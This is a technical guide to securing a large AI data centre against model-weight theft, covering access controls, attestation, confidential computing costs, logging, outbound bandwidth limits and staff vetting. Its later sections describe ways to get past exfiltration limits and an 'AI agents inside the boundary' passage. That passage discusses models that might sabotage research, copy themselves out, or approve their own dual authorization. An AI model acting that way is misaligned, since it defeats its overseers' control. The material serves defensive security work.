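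IA-2 requires each user to log in as an individual, and all three baselines add a second factor, such as a hardware key. If a BMC accepts only a password, the computer through which users reach it can require the second factor. A password vault can give each BMC a different random password, so that one leak does not open all 12,500, and release each password for an hour at a time. Several people often share an emergency account, and in the High baseline IA-2(5) requires each of them to authenticate individually before using it.

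AC-6 limits each account to the privileges its work requires. A technician who restarts failed servers doesn't need permission to replace firmware, and researchers shouldn't be able to start jobs with administrator rights. CM-5 restricts who can make changes, and the High baseline requires software to enforce those restrictions.

The developer can also limit how many servers an account can affect. If no account may restart or update more than 125 servers an hour, an intruder who stole one account would need 100 hours to reach the whole cluster. The limit might not save a training run, since losing one server can halt it, but it would give staff time to protect the rest of the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson recommend training software that can recompute only the lost part of a step, so that removing a suspect server would also waste less work.

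SI-7 requires tools that detect unauthorised changes to chosen software and firmware. The developer can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of each server's firmware with an approved list whenever the server restarts. Updates interrupt training, so the developer could install routine ones during the weekly rebuild from the master image. An urgent fix shouldn't wait for the next rebuild unless the developer can block the vulnerable service in the meantime.

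NVIDIA is concentrating more control over AI systems in ASTRA, a feature of its new BlueField-4 network processor. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes ASTRA as a single control point for setting up and isolating large AI systems. The developer would have fewer places to secure, but an intruder who took over ASTRA might undo the isolation everywhere.

An update signed with a key stolen from the manufacturer would still pass a signature check. An administrator with permission to change firmware could also abuse that permission, which is a reason to add two-person approval (CM-5(4)) to the baseline.

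### Sharing accelerators safely

An accelerator's memory may still hold one user's data when the next user's job begins. SC-4, in the Moderate and High baselines, requires the operator to prevent such leaks through shared resources. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes a reset of NVIDIA's H100 graphics processing unit (GPU) that deletes the GPU's communication keys and wipes its memory before the rest of the server can access that memory.

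The developer should reset accelerators between tenants and test whether the reset clears their memory. To test this, one tenant's job can fill the memory with a known pattern, and a second tenant's job can search for it. The developer should repeat the test after crashing the first job, because cleanup code that runs at a normal finish may not run after a crash. The developer should also clear and test local drives and the server's main memory in the same way.

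Dividing one accelerator among several tenants uses the hardware more fully but adds risk. Gu and colleagues cite research on isolation flaws in NVIDIA's feature for splitting a GPU. Guo and Tomlinson mention that tenants can overload the power or cooling, or use side-channel attacks to infer a neighbour's data from clues such as timing. They also cite work on Rowhammer, an attack that changes stored bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory and can badly damage a model's accuracy. Error-correcting memory repairs many such changes, so the developer should keep error correction switched on.

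The example site can avoid most of these problems by dedicating whole servers to the agency's service. Those servers would still share the storage system and management plane with the rest of the cluster. Within the service, the developer must also keep one customer's cached prompts out of another customer's answers.

### How attestation works

Secure boot makes a chip verify the signature on each piece of firmware before running it. Attestation then lets another program check which firmware the chip started with. Attestation is one of the stronger ways to meet IA-3, the control on device identity.

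Gu and colleagues reconstructed the process for the H100:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA gives the chip a unique secret key and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, it combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to create a second key, which it will use to sign reports.
3. A program called the verifier, running in a protected virtual machine on the server's CPU, collects the certificates that link both keys to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so that a compromised driver can't supply a false one.
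4. The verifier checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
5. The GPU sends a signed report containing 64 records, each with a fingerprint of a component such as its firmware or configuration.
6. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's approved values for that driver and firmware, checks their signatures, and compares them with the report.
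7. If everything matches, the user can put the GPU into service.

The CPU must supply a similar report about the virtual machine, because the verifier runs inside it. The developer can then store its weights encrypted and have a separate key server release the decryption key only to machines that pass both checks. The key server should send a fresh random number for each report to include, so that an attacker can't reuse an old report. A site without an internet connection would need local copies of NVIDIA's approved values and revocation records.

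Passing attestation shows that the GPU is genuine and started with approved firmware, but the firmware could still have flaws and the developer's own program could still be unsafe to run.

### What current chips can isolate

Confidential computing aims to keep data secret even from the server's administrators. On NVIDIA's systems, the CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and the GPU closes off part of its own memory. According to ACM Queue, firewalls on Hopper GPUs, including the H100, stop the CPU and other GPUs from reading that region directly.

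Gu and colleagues tried to read all the control registers on one H100 from the host server. In confidential mode, 99.78 per cent of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and NVIDIA hasn't published what most of its registers do. They also found that the system encrypts the contents of commands but exposes some information about them, which might let an attacker reorder, repeat or drop commands. They reported the problems to NVIDIA. Their experiments don't establish whether newer generations share these weaknesses.

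The SL5 draft requires stronger isolation. Under SC-49, the accelerator itself must control access to its memory, and the host must not be able to override it. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues cited NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, as an example of hardware that falls short. Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's protected environment, and the threat models of commercial products exclude physical attacks. The protected virtual machine on the CPU can fully configure the GPU, so an attacker who broke into it would also get past the GPU's protections. Gu and colleagues cite a series of flaws in the Intel and AMD technologies that protect such machines.

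NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin platform is now in production. The table compares it with the two earlier generations.

| | Hopper | Blackwell (HGX B200 and B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one protected group | One, or eight in a special mode | Up to eight | A full rack |
| Encrypted links between those GPUs | Not in the eight-GPU mode | Yes | Yes, according to NVIDIA |
| Isolation that doesn't rely on the CPU | No | No | Apparently not |

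NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption from Hopper's eight-GPU mode to improve performance. According to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*, that mode assigns all eight GPUs and their four switches to one virtual machine, so two tenants can't share the server.

Vera Rubin greatly increases the number of accelerators in one protected group. NVIDIA said in a briefing that the CPU's confidential computing feature made this rack-scale protection possible, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. NVIDIA designs that CPU itself, so a buyer has one fewer company to trust. But the accelerators still don't appear to isolate themselves independently, so the draft's main criticism of Blackwell probably applies to Vera Rubin too.

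Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require users to trust the CPU. Its firmware also checks that tasks run in an approved order, which addresses an attack in which a compromised host leaks data by combining individually permitted operations. Another option is to merge small operations into larger programs that the developer has verified, though this makes the software harder to build.

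Confidential computing is most useful at the example site if a separate company operates the cluster, because it can stop that company's administrators from accessing the weights. It adds less if the developer's own administrators control both the servers and the software inside the protected virtual machines.

### What confidential computing costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on the same server with confidential computing switched on and off.

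| Work on B200 accelerators | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Answering prompts on one accelerator, patched software | Under 1% in most tests |
| Answering prompts on four accelerators, tuned | About 1.5% |
| Answering prompts on eight accelerators, tuned | About 3% |
| Same eight accelerators, very short answers | About 14% |
| Answering prompts on one accelerator, standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight accelerators, 16-bit arithmetic | 10–13% |
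| Training on eight accelerators, 8-bit arithmetic | 24% |

Both authors work at Confidential.ai, which may benefit from low figures. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, similarly claims up to 98 per cent of normal speed for answering prompts. Paired testing is a sound method, but a buyer should repeat the tests with its own model.

Most of the 34 to 39 per cent loss came from software that made the accelerator wait while it copied each result back to the CPU. Moving the copying to a background task removed nearly all of it. There is also a charge for each command that the CPU sends to the accelerator, at least 12 microseconds in their tests:

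extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds

One common serving program sent about 185 commands per step. The formula gives a delay of 2.2 milliseconds for that number of commands, and the measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds. Bundling the commands together avoids most of this delay.

The overhead in training comes from encrypting traffic between accelerators, which is harder to avoid. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) suggests reducing this overhead by changing how much data the accelerators exchange in each operation.

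At $2 per accelerator-hour, running the agency's service on 200 servers costs $76,800 a day. A 3 per cent loss would add about $2,300 a day, but standard software could waste more than $26,000. The model's size is a bigger obstacle. Each B200 in the tests had 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight have less than 1.5 terabytes in total, but the example model needs 2 terabytes. The developer could compress the weights to half a byte each, if the answers remained good enough, or buy accelerators with more memory.

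Splitting the model across two servers would be slow, because confidential mode blocks direct transfers between an accelerator and a network card. Data has to pass through the CPU instead, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes a second, a fifth of a 400-gigabit port's capacity.

The same restriction affects training. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10 to 13 per cent, which would be worth $480,000 to $624,000 a day at the example site. They measured it within a single server, without testing traffic between servers, and a run across 12,500 servers could lose far more. TDISP, a standard for connecting devices directly to a protected virtual machine, could remove the detour once GPUs, network cards and servers all support it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims nearly the same performance as without encryption across a single Vera Rubin rack, but 100,000 accelerators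 would fill nearly 1,400 such racks.

For now, the developer would do better to use confidential computing for the agency's service, where the overhead has been measured and is small. The training cluster can rely on network partitions, physical protection and strict limits on administrators until someone measures the overhead at that scale.

### Deciding what to log

Guo and Tomlinson call for automated logging wherever data moves, and for records that trace data from its arrival to its influence on the weights. They want operators to do this without slowing the cluster, but don't estimate how much log data this would produce. Under AU-2, the operator chooses which events to log and must explain why they are sufficient for investigating incidents.

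The volume depends on how much each server records:

daily volume = bytes per second per server × 12,500 servers × 86,400 seconds

Every kilobyte per second therefore adds 1.08 terabytes a day across the site. The rates below are invented, and the developer should replace them with measurements from a few dozen of its own servers.

| Type of record | Kilobytes per second per server | Terabytes per day | What to keep |
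|---|---|---|---|
| Logins, administrator commands, firmware and settings changes | 0.1 | 0.1 | Everything, for a year |
| Programs started and files opened | 5 | 5.4 | Everything, for 90 days |
| Summaries of network connections | 5 | 5.4 | Everything, for 90 days |
| Accelerator and BMC readings | 15 | 16.2 | Full detail for a week, then one-minute averages until day 90 |
| Every request to the operating system, plus debugging messages | 1,000 | 1,080 | Only for selected servers during an investigation |

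Collecting everything would produce about 1.1 petabytes a day, or 404 petabytes a year. With the choices in the table, the site would collect 27 terabytes a day and store a little over 1.1 petabytes at any time. The High baseline's AU-12(3) lets authorised staff change what the system logs, so they can turn on the detailed records quickly. The developer should keep any record of access to the weights for the full year, because it may not discover a theft for months.

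Records from the AI gateway are much smaller but more sensitive. A million pairs of agency prompts and answers a day, at 10 kilobytes a pair, would add only 10 gigabytes a day. Because these logs would contain claimants' records, they need at least as much protection as the prompts.

Reviewing the logs, which AU-6 requires, may be harder than storing them. If the records in the first two rows average 500 bytes each, the site produces about 11 billion of them a day. A detection rule that wrongly flagged one in 10 million would raise 1,100 false alarms a day. If each took ten minutes to check, they would occupy 23 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The developer should therefore combine several signs before raising an alarm. For example, a rule could flag a server when its firmware changes without a matching work order and it then contacts an unfamiliar address.

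Even a well-chosen set of logs has gaps. Operating system logs don't record the contents of RDMA transfers or the calculations inside an accelerator, and confidential mode disables detailed GPU profiling because it could reveal protected data. The logs might show that an approved job loaded the weights, but not what the job did with them. If the key server records every key it releases, along with the job, the person who submitted it and the signed program, investigators will have a starting point.

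## Preventing model weights from leaving the facility

To steal the example site's model, a thief has to get 2 terabytes out of the building, over a network or on a drive. SP 800-53 has no control specifically for model weights, but several of its controls protect them if the operator names the weights when filling in the controls' parameters. Different controls matter at different stages of the model's life.

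### Following the weights through the site

| Stage | Where the weights are | Main controls | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Accelerator memory across the cluster | CM-7(5), SC-7(21) | Let only approved programs run there, and isolate those servers from the rest of the site |
| Checkpointing | The network between servers and storage | AC-4 | Let checkpoints travel only to named storage systems |
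| Storage | Drives and backups | SC-28 | Encrypt every copy and keep the keys elsewhere |
| Inference | Accelerator memory behind the AI gateway | SC-7, SC-7(10) | Send answers out by one monitored route, limit how much can leave, and test the limit |
| Transfer | A link or drive going to another site | AC-3(2) | Have two people approve each export |

The High baseline includes all of these except AC-3(2) and SC-7(10), which the developer would have to add.

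AC-4 governs where information may travel, regardless of who may read it. An engineer who is allowed to open a checkpoint to investigate a fault could still be unable to send it to her laptop. Under CM-7(5), the developer can leave general file-transfer programs off the list of software approved for the compute servers.

Dual authorization (AC-3(2)) has to cover more than the export command. An administrator who can add a storage destination, release a decryption key or raise a limit on outbound traffic can get the weights out without requesting an export. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing the control by splitting a secret between two people, so that neither can act alone. NIST suggests rotating the duty among different people to make collusion harder.

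At least one developer, Anthropic, already uses several of these measures. *Activating ASL3 Protections* (May 2025) describes preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth, lists of approved programs and two-party authorization for access to weights. Anthropic aimed these measures mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, so its experience provides little evidence of how they would perform against state attackers.

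### Checkpoints as copies of the model

If a developer saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and keeps each one for 30 days, it holds 1,440 checkpoints, each with a full set of weights. A thief needs only about 2 of the 30 terabytes in a single checkpoint, because the other 28 are working values that matter only for resuming training.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system, with strong integrity and access controls. The developer could also keep fewer checkpoints. If it kept the last 12 and one from each of the past 30 days, it would have about 42 to guard. It shouldn't keep far fewer than that, because staff may discover weeks later that someone tampered with the training run, and would then need a checkpoint from before the attack.

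SC-28 covers stored information. The developer can give each checkpoint its own encryption key and destroy the key when it deletes the checkpoint, which makes any leftover copy on a backup or discarded drive unreadable. The keys should be kept in dedicated hardware (SC-28(3), which is in no baseline) and on a different system from the checkpoints. The developer should also sign a fingerprint of each checkpoint when saving it and verify the fingerprint before resuming training from it. Otherwise, tampering with one checkpoint could affect every later one.

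Informal copies are the most likely to escape these rules. A research team may copy a checkpoint to its own servers for a test and leave it there. AC-4 rules can prevent this by requiring the team to run its tests where the checkpoints are already stored.

### The Weight Enclave

The SL5 design has two layers. The outer layer is a network with no connection to any outside network, where staff develop models and run experiments. Inside it are one or more Weight Enclaves, for systems that need direct access to protected weights, such as those that train or run the model or study its internal workings. Enclaves run only tested and signed code, and the draft bans interactive programming in them. This would slow researchers down, since they could no longer try a line of code on the real model and change it a minute later.

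The draft's main defence against theft over a network is a hardware limit on how much data can leave an enclave each second. An intruder with an administrator's account could raise a limit set in software, but a physical limit on the link would hold even if the intruder controlled every server inside undetected. Guo and Tomlinson briefly mention the idea as an option for some high-security AI data centres.

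Only outbound data needs such a tight limit. Training data and software can enter much faster over a separate one-way link. To stay under the limit, Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving systems that use a lot of data into the enclave and sending out only what people need, such as a model's final answer without its intermediate reasoning.

The example site couldn't meet every requirement in the draft while serving its agency, because the service needs an outside connection. It could still build an enclave around the servers that hold weights and limit the traffic leaving through the AI gateway.

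### How long a theft would take

A bandwidth limit doesn't depend on knowing how an attacker will get in. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, as Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, point out. For a larger file, the limit determines how long the theft takes:

time = size of the weights in bits ÷ outbound bits per second

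The example model is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The last column below shows how many plain-text answers the same link could carry, at 5 kilobytes (roughly 800 words) each.

| Outbound limit | Time to send the weights | Answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 21.6 billion |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 2.2 billion |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 216 million |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 2.2 million |

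If the agency's staff receive a million answers a day, the average rate is about 0.46 Mbit/s, which is under the lowest limit. If all the answers go out during an eight-hour working day, the rate rises to 1.4 Mbit/s, which exceeds that limit unless the answers are compressed. Rinberg and colleagues say that gzip, a common compression program, shrinks most text to about a third of its size, and that methods using a language model can reach about a tenth. They count at most 17 bits for each token (a word or part of one) even without compression, so 1 Mbit/s carries about 59,000 tokens a second.

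Suppose a mass-market service sends 100 million people ten pages of text each per day, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes. That text adds up to 3 terabytes a day, more than the size of the model. A link fast enough for that traffic could carry the weights out in 16 hours. If each person also received one image a day, the time would fall to about 19 minutes.

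Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave. Otherwise, the operator needs other controls. The researchers focus mainly on a developer that uses its best model for its own research, where the outputs may be small. The limit also suits the agency's service, but a developer with a popular chatbot would have to run a less valuable model for the public on separate servers or accept a much weaker limit.

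### Compression and the choice of limit

Brown and colleagues estimate that an attacker could compress a model's weights by a factor of 16 to 100 before sending them out, because the attacker can accept damage to the model and repair it later with some retraining. The estimate is relative to weights stored at two bytes each, so the equivalent range for the example model, which uses one byte per weight, is 8 to 50.

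Delay helps only if the developer uses the time to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues model the chance that a theft succeeds as

chance of success = (1 − *p*)^*T*

where *p* is the chance of detection each day and *T* is the number of days needed. The table assumes a limit of 1 Mbit/s and a 1 per cent chance of detection each day.

| Form of the stolen weights | Size | Time needed | Chance of finishing undetected |
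|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per parameter | 2 TB | 185 days | 16% |
| Compressed 16 times | 250 GB | 23 days | 79% |
| Compressed 100 times | 40 GB | 3.7 days | 96% |

The evidence for these compression figures comes from models far smaller than the example site's. A model with 1.5 billion parameters lost only 1.6 percentage points on a general knowledge test after compression to 1.15 bits per parameter and retraining. A model with 7 billion parameters lost about nine points at roughly twice as many bits per parameter, though it received much less retraining. For higher compression, Brown and colleagues rely partly on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, without fully testing how well the compressed model worked. A developer should plan for compression by a factor of 16 and treat a factor of 100 as possible.

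It can then work backwards from how long the weights need to stay secret:

outbound limit = compressed size in bits ÷ required time in seconds

Keeping 250 gigabytes from leaving the facility within a year requires limiting outbound traffic to about 63 kilobits a second, or 685 megabytes a day. The agency's answers total 5 gigabytes a day, so they would fit only if the developer compressed them to less than a seventh of their size and delayed some at busy times. If the weights were compressed by a factor of 100, the limit would fall to about 10 kilobits a second, and the agency's service would no longer fit by ordinary means.

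Rinberg and colleagues tested a more extreme arrangement, in which the large model sends out only yes-or-no answers to a smaller model's questions. Among problems that the smaller model had first got wrong and the large model had got right, the smaller model solved 23 to 72 per cent in easier sets after ten such answers, but only 7 to 38 per cent in harder ones. On the easier sets, it did about as well when it answered its own questions. In the main tests, the large model could also see the correct answers, which it couldn't do in real use. The method is too unproven for claims decisions at a benefits agency.

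### Other ways around the limit

The limit must apply to the total traffic leaving the enclave, including traffic from BMC networks, backups and a manufacturer's remote support connection. If each of the 12,500 servers had its own limit of 1 Mbit/s, an intruder who controlled them all could send a different piece of the model from each and copy the whole model out in 21 minutes. If two enclaves held the same weights, an intruder who controlled both could halve the time by sending half the model from each.

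The site might collect 27 terabytes of logs each day, more than 13 times the size of the model, so a link fast enough to send them to an outside log store would defeat the limit. The log store should stay inside the enclave, and only alerts should leave.

A patient attacker who controls the servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a second, trusted server rerun the model with the same random seed and look for words that the model was unlikely to have chosen. On a 30-billion-parameter model, this check cut the share of output that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent. The paper estimates that, with the check, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The second server also needs the weights, so it belongs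 inside the enclave too.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that if a model's weights take months or years to leak, the model may no longer be worth having by the end. That is plausible for a commercial product in a fast-moving market, but less reassuring if the danger lies in what the model can do. A model that can help attack a power grid keeps that ability after a better model appears.

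Network limits don't stop a thief who carries out a drive. Carrying out 2 terabytes in five minutes moves data as fast as a 53 Gbit/s connection. Brown and colleagues exclude such thieves from their analysis, but the developer has to account for them. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless without the key, and checks at the exit (PE-3(2)) may detect the drive.

An attacker can also copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The bandwidth limit offers little protection against this, because two million answers a day would be plenty of training material. Brown and colleagues note that such copies typically perform much worse than the original. The developer can log queries, screen prompts and cap how much each account may ask.

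Insights into how to train better models are even smaller than the weights, and RAND warns that they can leak through conversations or a screen that others can see. It also warns that stealing them could save a rival years of work. An enclave that protects only the weights leaves these insights exposed.

If prevention fails, a hidden mark in the weights may help the developer trace where and when the theft happened. Brown and colleagues added such a mark to a single layer of a small model in a tenth of a second, and it survived further training. They didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. They also tried to make weights harder to compress, but this raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10 per cent.

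### Training across several sites

Thiergart and colleagues confine each Weight Enclave to one facility and bar direct network links between enclaves. Transfers that exceed the outbound limit must travel on encrypted physical media. By contrast, the Microsoft fibre links that Guo and Tomlinson cite let several data centres work on the same model almost in real time.

Training across two buildings requires far more bandwidth than a limit of 1 Mbit/s allows. If the example site and a second building exchanged 2 terabytes of updates every 30 seconds, the link would have to carry about 530 Gbit/s in each direction. At 1 Mbit/s, a single exchange would take 185 days. A courier could deliver a drive in an hour, but that is still too slow for a training run that needs 2,880 exchanges a day.

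The draft mentions a daily exchange by courier as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It says that training across sites may otherwise be infeasible. Couriers would also reintroduce the risk of drives leaving the building, so each trip would need approval by two people, a sealed container and a separate route for the key.

The draft does allow network links between other parts of the SL5 network, such as a data centre and a research office, if paired encryptors from different manufacturers protect each link. The second device encrypts the output of the first. If each device had an independent 1 in 100 chance of containing a serious flaw, both would be flawed in 1 case in 10,000. Using different manufacturers makes independence more likely but can't guarantee it, because both devices may contain the same type of chip or software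 library. The draft also requires each device to contain a cryptographic module validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for such modules.

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether even this would protect long-distance links from the most capable states, and they ask readers for evidence. If it would, they may change the rule on enclaves. Even with better encryption, though, an intruder in one enclave could use a fast link to send the weights to another with a less well guarded exit and take them out there.

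A developer should keep its training run in one building if it fits. If the run needs two buildings, the developer could treat them as a single enclave, with the same High controls at each, paired encryptors on the link between them, and one combined limit on everything that leaves the pair. This would break the SL5 draft's single-facility rule, but it would still be much safer than two buildings with separate internet connections and no common limit.

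### AI agents inside the boundary

An AI agent may misuse its access rights because an outsider has planted instructions in a document it reads, or because training gave it aims that its developer didn't intend. Guo and Tomlinson count agents as possible insiders, but their draft has no separate set of controls for agents.

Thiergart and colleagues describe models that might sabotage research or try to copy themselves out of the facility as a distinct kind of insider threat. They leave specific measures to a later version because, they say, defences against states already address much of this threat. That is true of the hardware limit, which works the same way whether a person or a program sends the data. The draft also keeps experimental code written by models out of the Weight Enclaves and runs it in confined environments with few privileges.

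Other controls transfer less well. Dual authorization requires two people to approve a request, but an agent that could use both their accounts could approve its own. The developer should require each approver to press a physical security key, and should never count an agent as one of the two. The output check proposed by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues detects a server that tampers with the model's answers, but not a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour.

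Screening incoming data under AC-4 should stop some planted instructions, and under the SL5 draft all outside data stays in a separate area until it passes screening. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that current detection methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. An agent should therefore have only the access that the developer would be willing to see an attacker use.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A bandwidth limit is a poor defence against such attacks, which may need only a few kilobytes, so the boundary also has to restrict where traffic can go. SC-7(5), in the Moderate and High baselines, requires operators to block all network traffic except what they have specifically allowed.

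Test environments need that rule as much as the live service does, even if they hold no weights. Before each test, the developer should run a harmless program inside the environment to try to reach outside addresses, and a person should confirm that every attempt failed. SC-7(10) calls for similar tests of the defences against theft. In these tests, the developer could try to send out a 2-terabyte file of random data by every route it knows, including the BMC network and the backup system, and measure how much gets through.

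## Vetting people and hardware suppliers

The operator also has to decide whom to let near the cluster and whose hardware to put in it, because a limit on outbound traffic won't stop a technician from stealing a drive or reveal that an accelerator left the factory with a hidden flaw. Guo and Tomlinson don't cover staff or suppliers, so for now the operator must work mainly from the general controls in SP 800-53.

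### Who can reach the cluster

PS-2 requires the organisation to give every position a risk rating and to set screening criteria for it. The rating reflects the harm that someone in the job could do. Federal agencies assign ratings with a shared tool, the Position Designation System, as directed by the *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

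Seniority is a poor guide to that harm. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites a news report that an intern sabotaged model training by altering code. Few details are public, but an intern with write access to training code could do this. The ratings below are one possible set for the example site.

| Who | Harm they could do | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
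| Cluster operators | Change any server through the management plane | The deepest screening and close monitoring |
| Researchers | Run programs that read the weights, often from another city | Deep screening for those who need the weights, less for the rest |
| Guards | Let someone in, or ignore an alarm | Deep screening, even though the landlord employs them |
| Electricians and cooling engineers | Cut the power, or hide a device above a ceiling | Basic screening, and an escort inside the halls |
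| Manufacturers' technicians | Open servers and connect their own tools | A list of approved names, and an escort |

PS-3 requires the developer to screen people before giving them access and to rescreen them under conditions the developer chooses. The control sets no minimum depth for the screening, so a quick search of criminal records might satisfy it. PS-7 extends personnel rules to outside companies, including the landlord's guard contractor, which must tell the developer when a guard with a badge leaves the job.

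Under PS-6, people sign an access agreement before they get access and sign again when its terms change. The signature records that the person accepted monitoring, which helps if the developer later has to act on what the monitoring finds, but it won't deter a spy.

Under MA-5, the developer keeps a list of authorised repair technicians, and a qualified employee supervises anyone doing repairs without the necessary access rights.

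PM-12 calls for an insider threat programme with a team drawn from several departments. NIST says that workplace behaviour, such as continuing conflict with colleagues, often precedes some types of insider crime. The team has to combine what different departments know. For example, security staff may see only that an administrator copied an unusual number of files, while the personnel department knows that she resigned last week. NIST also wants lawyers on the team, because using personnel records for this raises privacy concerns.

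### What a clearance covers and an employer can't

Commercial background checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). A government clearance covers much more, and the table compares it with what a private US employer can do. State laws vary, so a developer needs legal advice before relying on the right-hand column.

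| Subject | Government clearance | Private employer |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | Investigators search government records, using fingerprints | May buy a report with the person's written permission |
| Finances | Investigators look for debts and unexplained wealth | May buy a credit report with permission, though some states restrict this |
| Foreign contacts and travel | Investigators ask, and can consult intelligence files | May ask, but has few ways to check the answers |
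| Mental health | Investigators may ask about treatment | Disability law bars most such questions before a job offer and limits them afterwards |
| Lie detector | Some agencies require one | Federal law forbids it for most private jobs |
| A false answer | Can be a crime | Usually leads to dismissal at most |

The biggest gap in vetting is foreign contacts. An employer can ask a candidate whether a foreign official has ever offered her money, but cannot check her answer with an intelligence service.

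The deeper investigation can also apply to people who don't handle secrets. The federal *PV Basics Fact Sheet* says national security vetting covers positions that could materially affect national security, "with or without access to classified information". Guarding a dangerous model seems to fit that description, except that the developer's employees don't hold government positions.

Gekker and colleagues suggest that the government either extend clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles or run selected parts of the background investigation, such as a check for ties to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. The experts they consulted ranked enhanced vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not place it among the ten most important priorities. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers but isn't a vetting firm.

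Developers may be able to get government help with vetting personnel. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, a deadline that fell in early October. The partnerships may include help with personnel vetting, but companies have no right to it. A developer should ask the National Security Agency's AI Security Center what is now available.

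### The five sensitivity levels

The SL5 draft gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Thiergart and colleagues base these levels on the position's access to protected models and to the infrastructure that secures them. The sensitivity levels are separate from the similarly named SL1 to SL5, which grade defences by the attacker they should withstand.

| Level | Vetting | Obligations in the access agreement |
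|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) | Disclosure form | Confidentiality; accept monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the person and references | Give notice of travel; accept dual authorization |
| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | Same as SenL-4 | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

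The form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government clearance questionnaire but checked against sources that a private company can lawfully use. The company rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and sooner if someone moves to a higher level or monitoring finds a problem. Since the intervals differ by only five months, the extra protection at SenL-5 comes mostly from interviews and monitoring. Monitoring at the lowest two levels consists of periodic criminal checks and account audits, while at SenL-5 the company intensively monitors everything a person does on restricted systems.

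Some of these measures may conflict with state law. California voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so the restrictions on departing custodians may have to be narrower there. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring in California and Illinois among their unresolved questions.

They also doubt that private vetting can be good enough. They call the five levels the closest that companies can feasibly get to government clearances on their own, and say that going further may require classified contracts, information sharing with the government or new legal authority. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers have acknowledged that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

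Full government vetting would not catch every insider either. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI both held clearances while they spied for Moscow. Gekker and colleagues cite two more recent cases that call for different defences. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities to get remote IT jobs at US companies, which a careful in-person identity check should catch. A former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit was a real employee, so the useful controls were limits on what he could copy. The developer should assume that its vetting will eventually pass the wrong person, so it needs dual authorization for exporting weights.

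### Privacy, discrimination and foreign researchers

Vetting on this scale collects information that a foreign intelligence service would want. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background investigation records on about 21.5 million people. An AI developer that stored thousands of Private SF-86 forms, which list details such as each administrator's debts and foreign relatives, would create a smaller target of the same kind. It could reduce the risk by keeping the forms on a separate system, deleting the details once it had made a decision, and asking people at the lower levels for less information. The SL5 draft requires the form for everyone, which seems excessive for a receptionist who can't enter the data halls.

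False alarms are a problem too. Suppose the developer screens 2,000 people, two of whom work for a foreign intelligence service. If the screening flags 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else, it will flag about 42 people, of whom 40 are innocent. A flag therefore justifies further questions and perhaps a temporary limit on access, but not dismissal.

Those 40 people may not be a random selection. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Federal law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and a rule excluding everyone from certain countries would also drive researchers towards competitors overseas.

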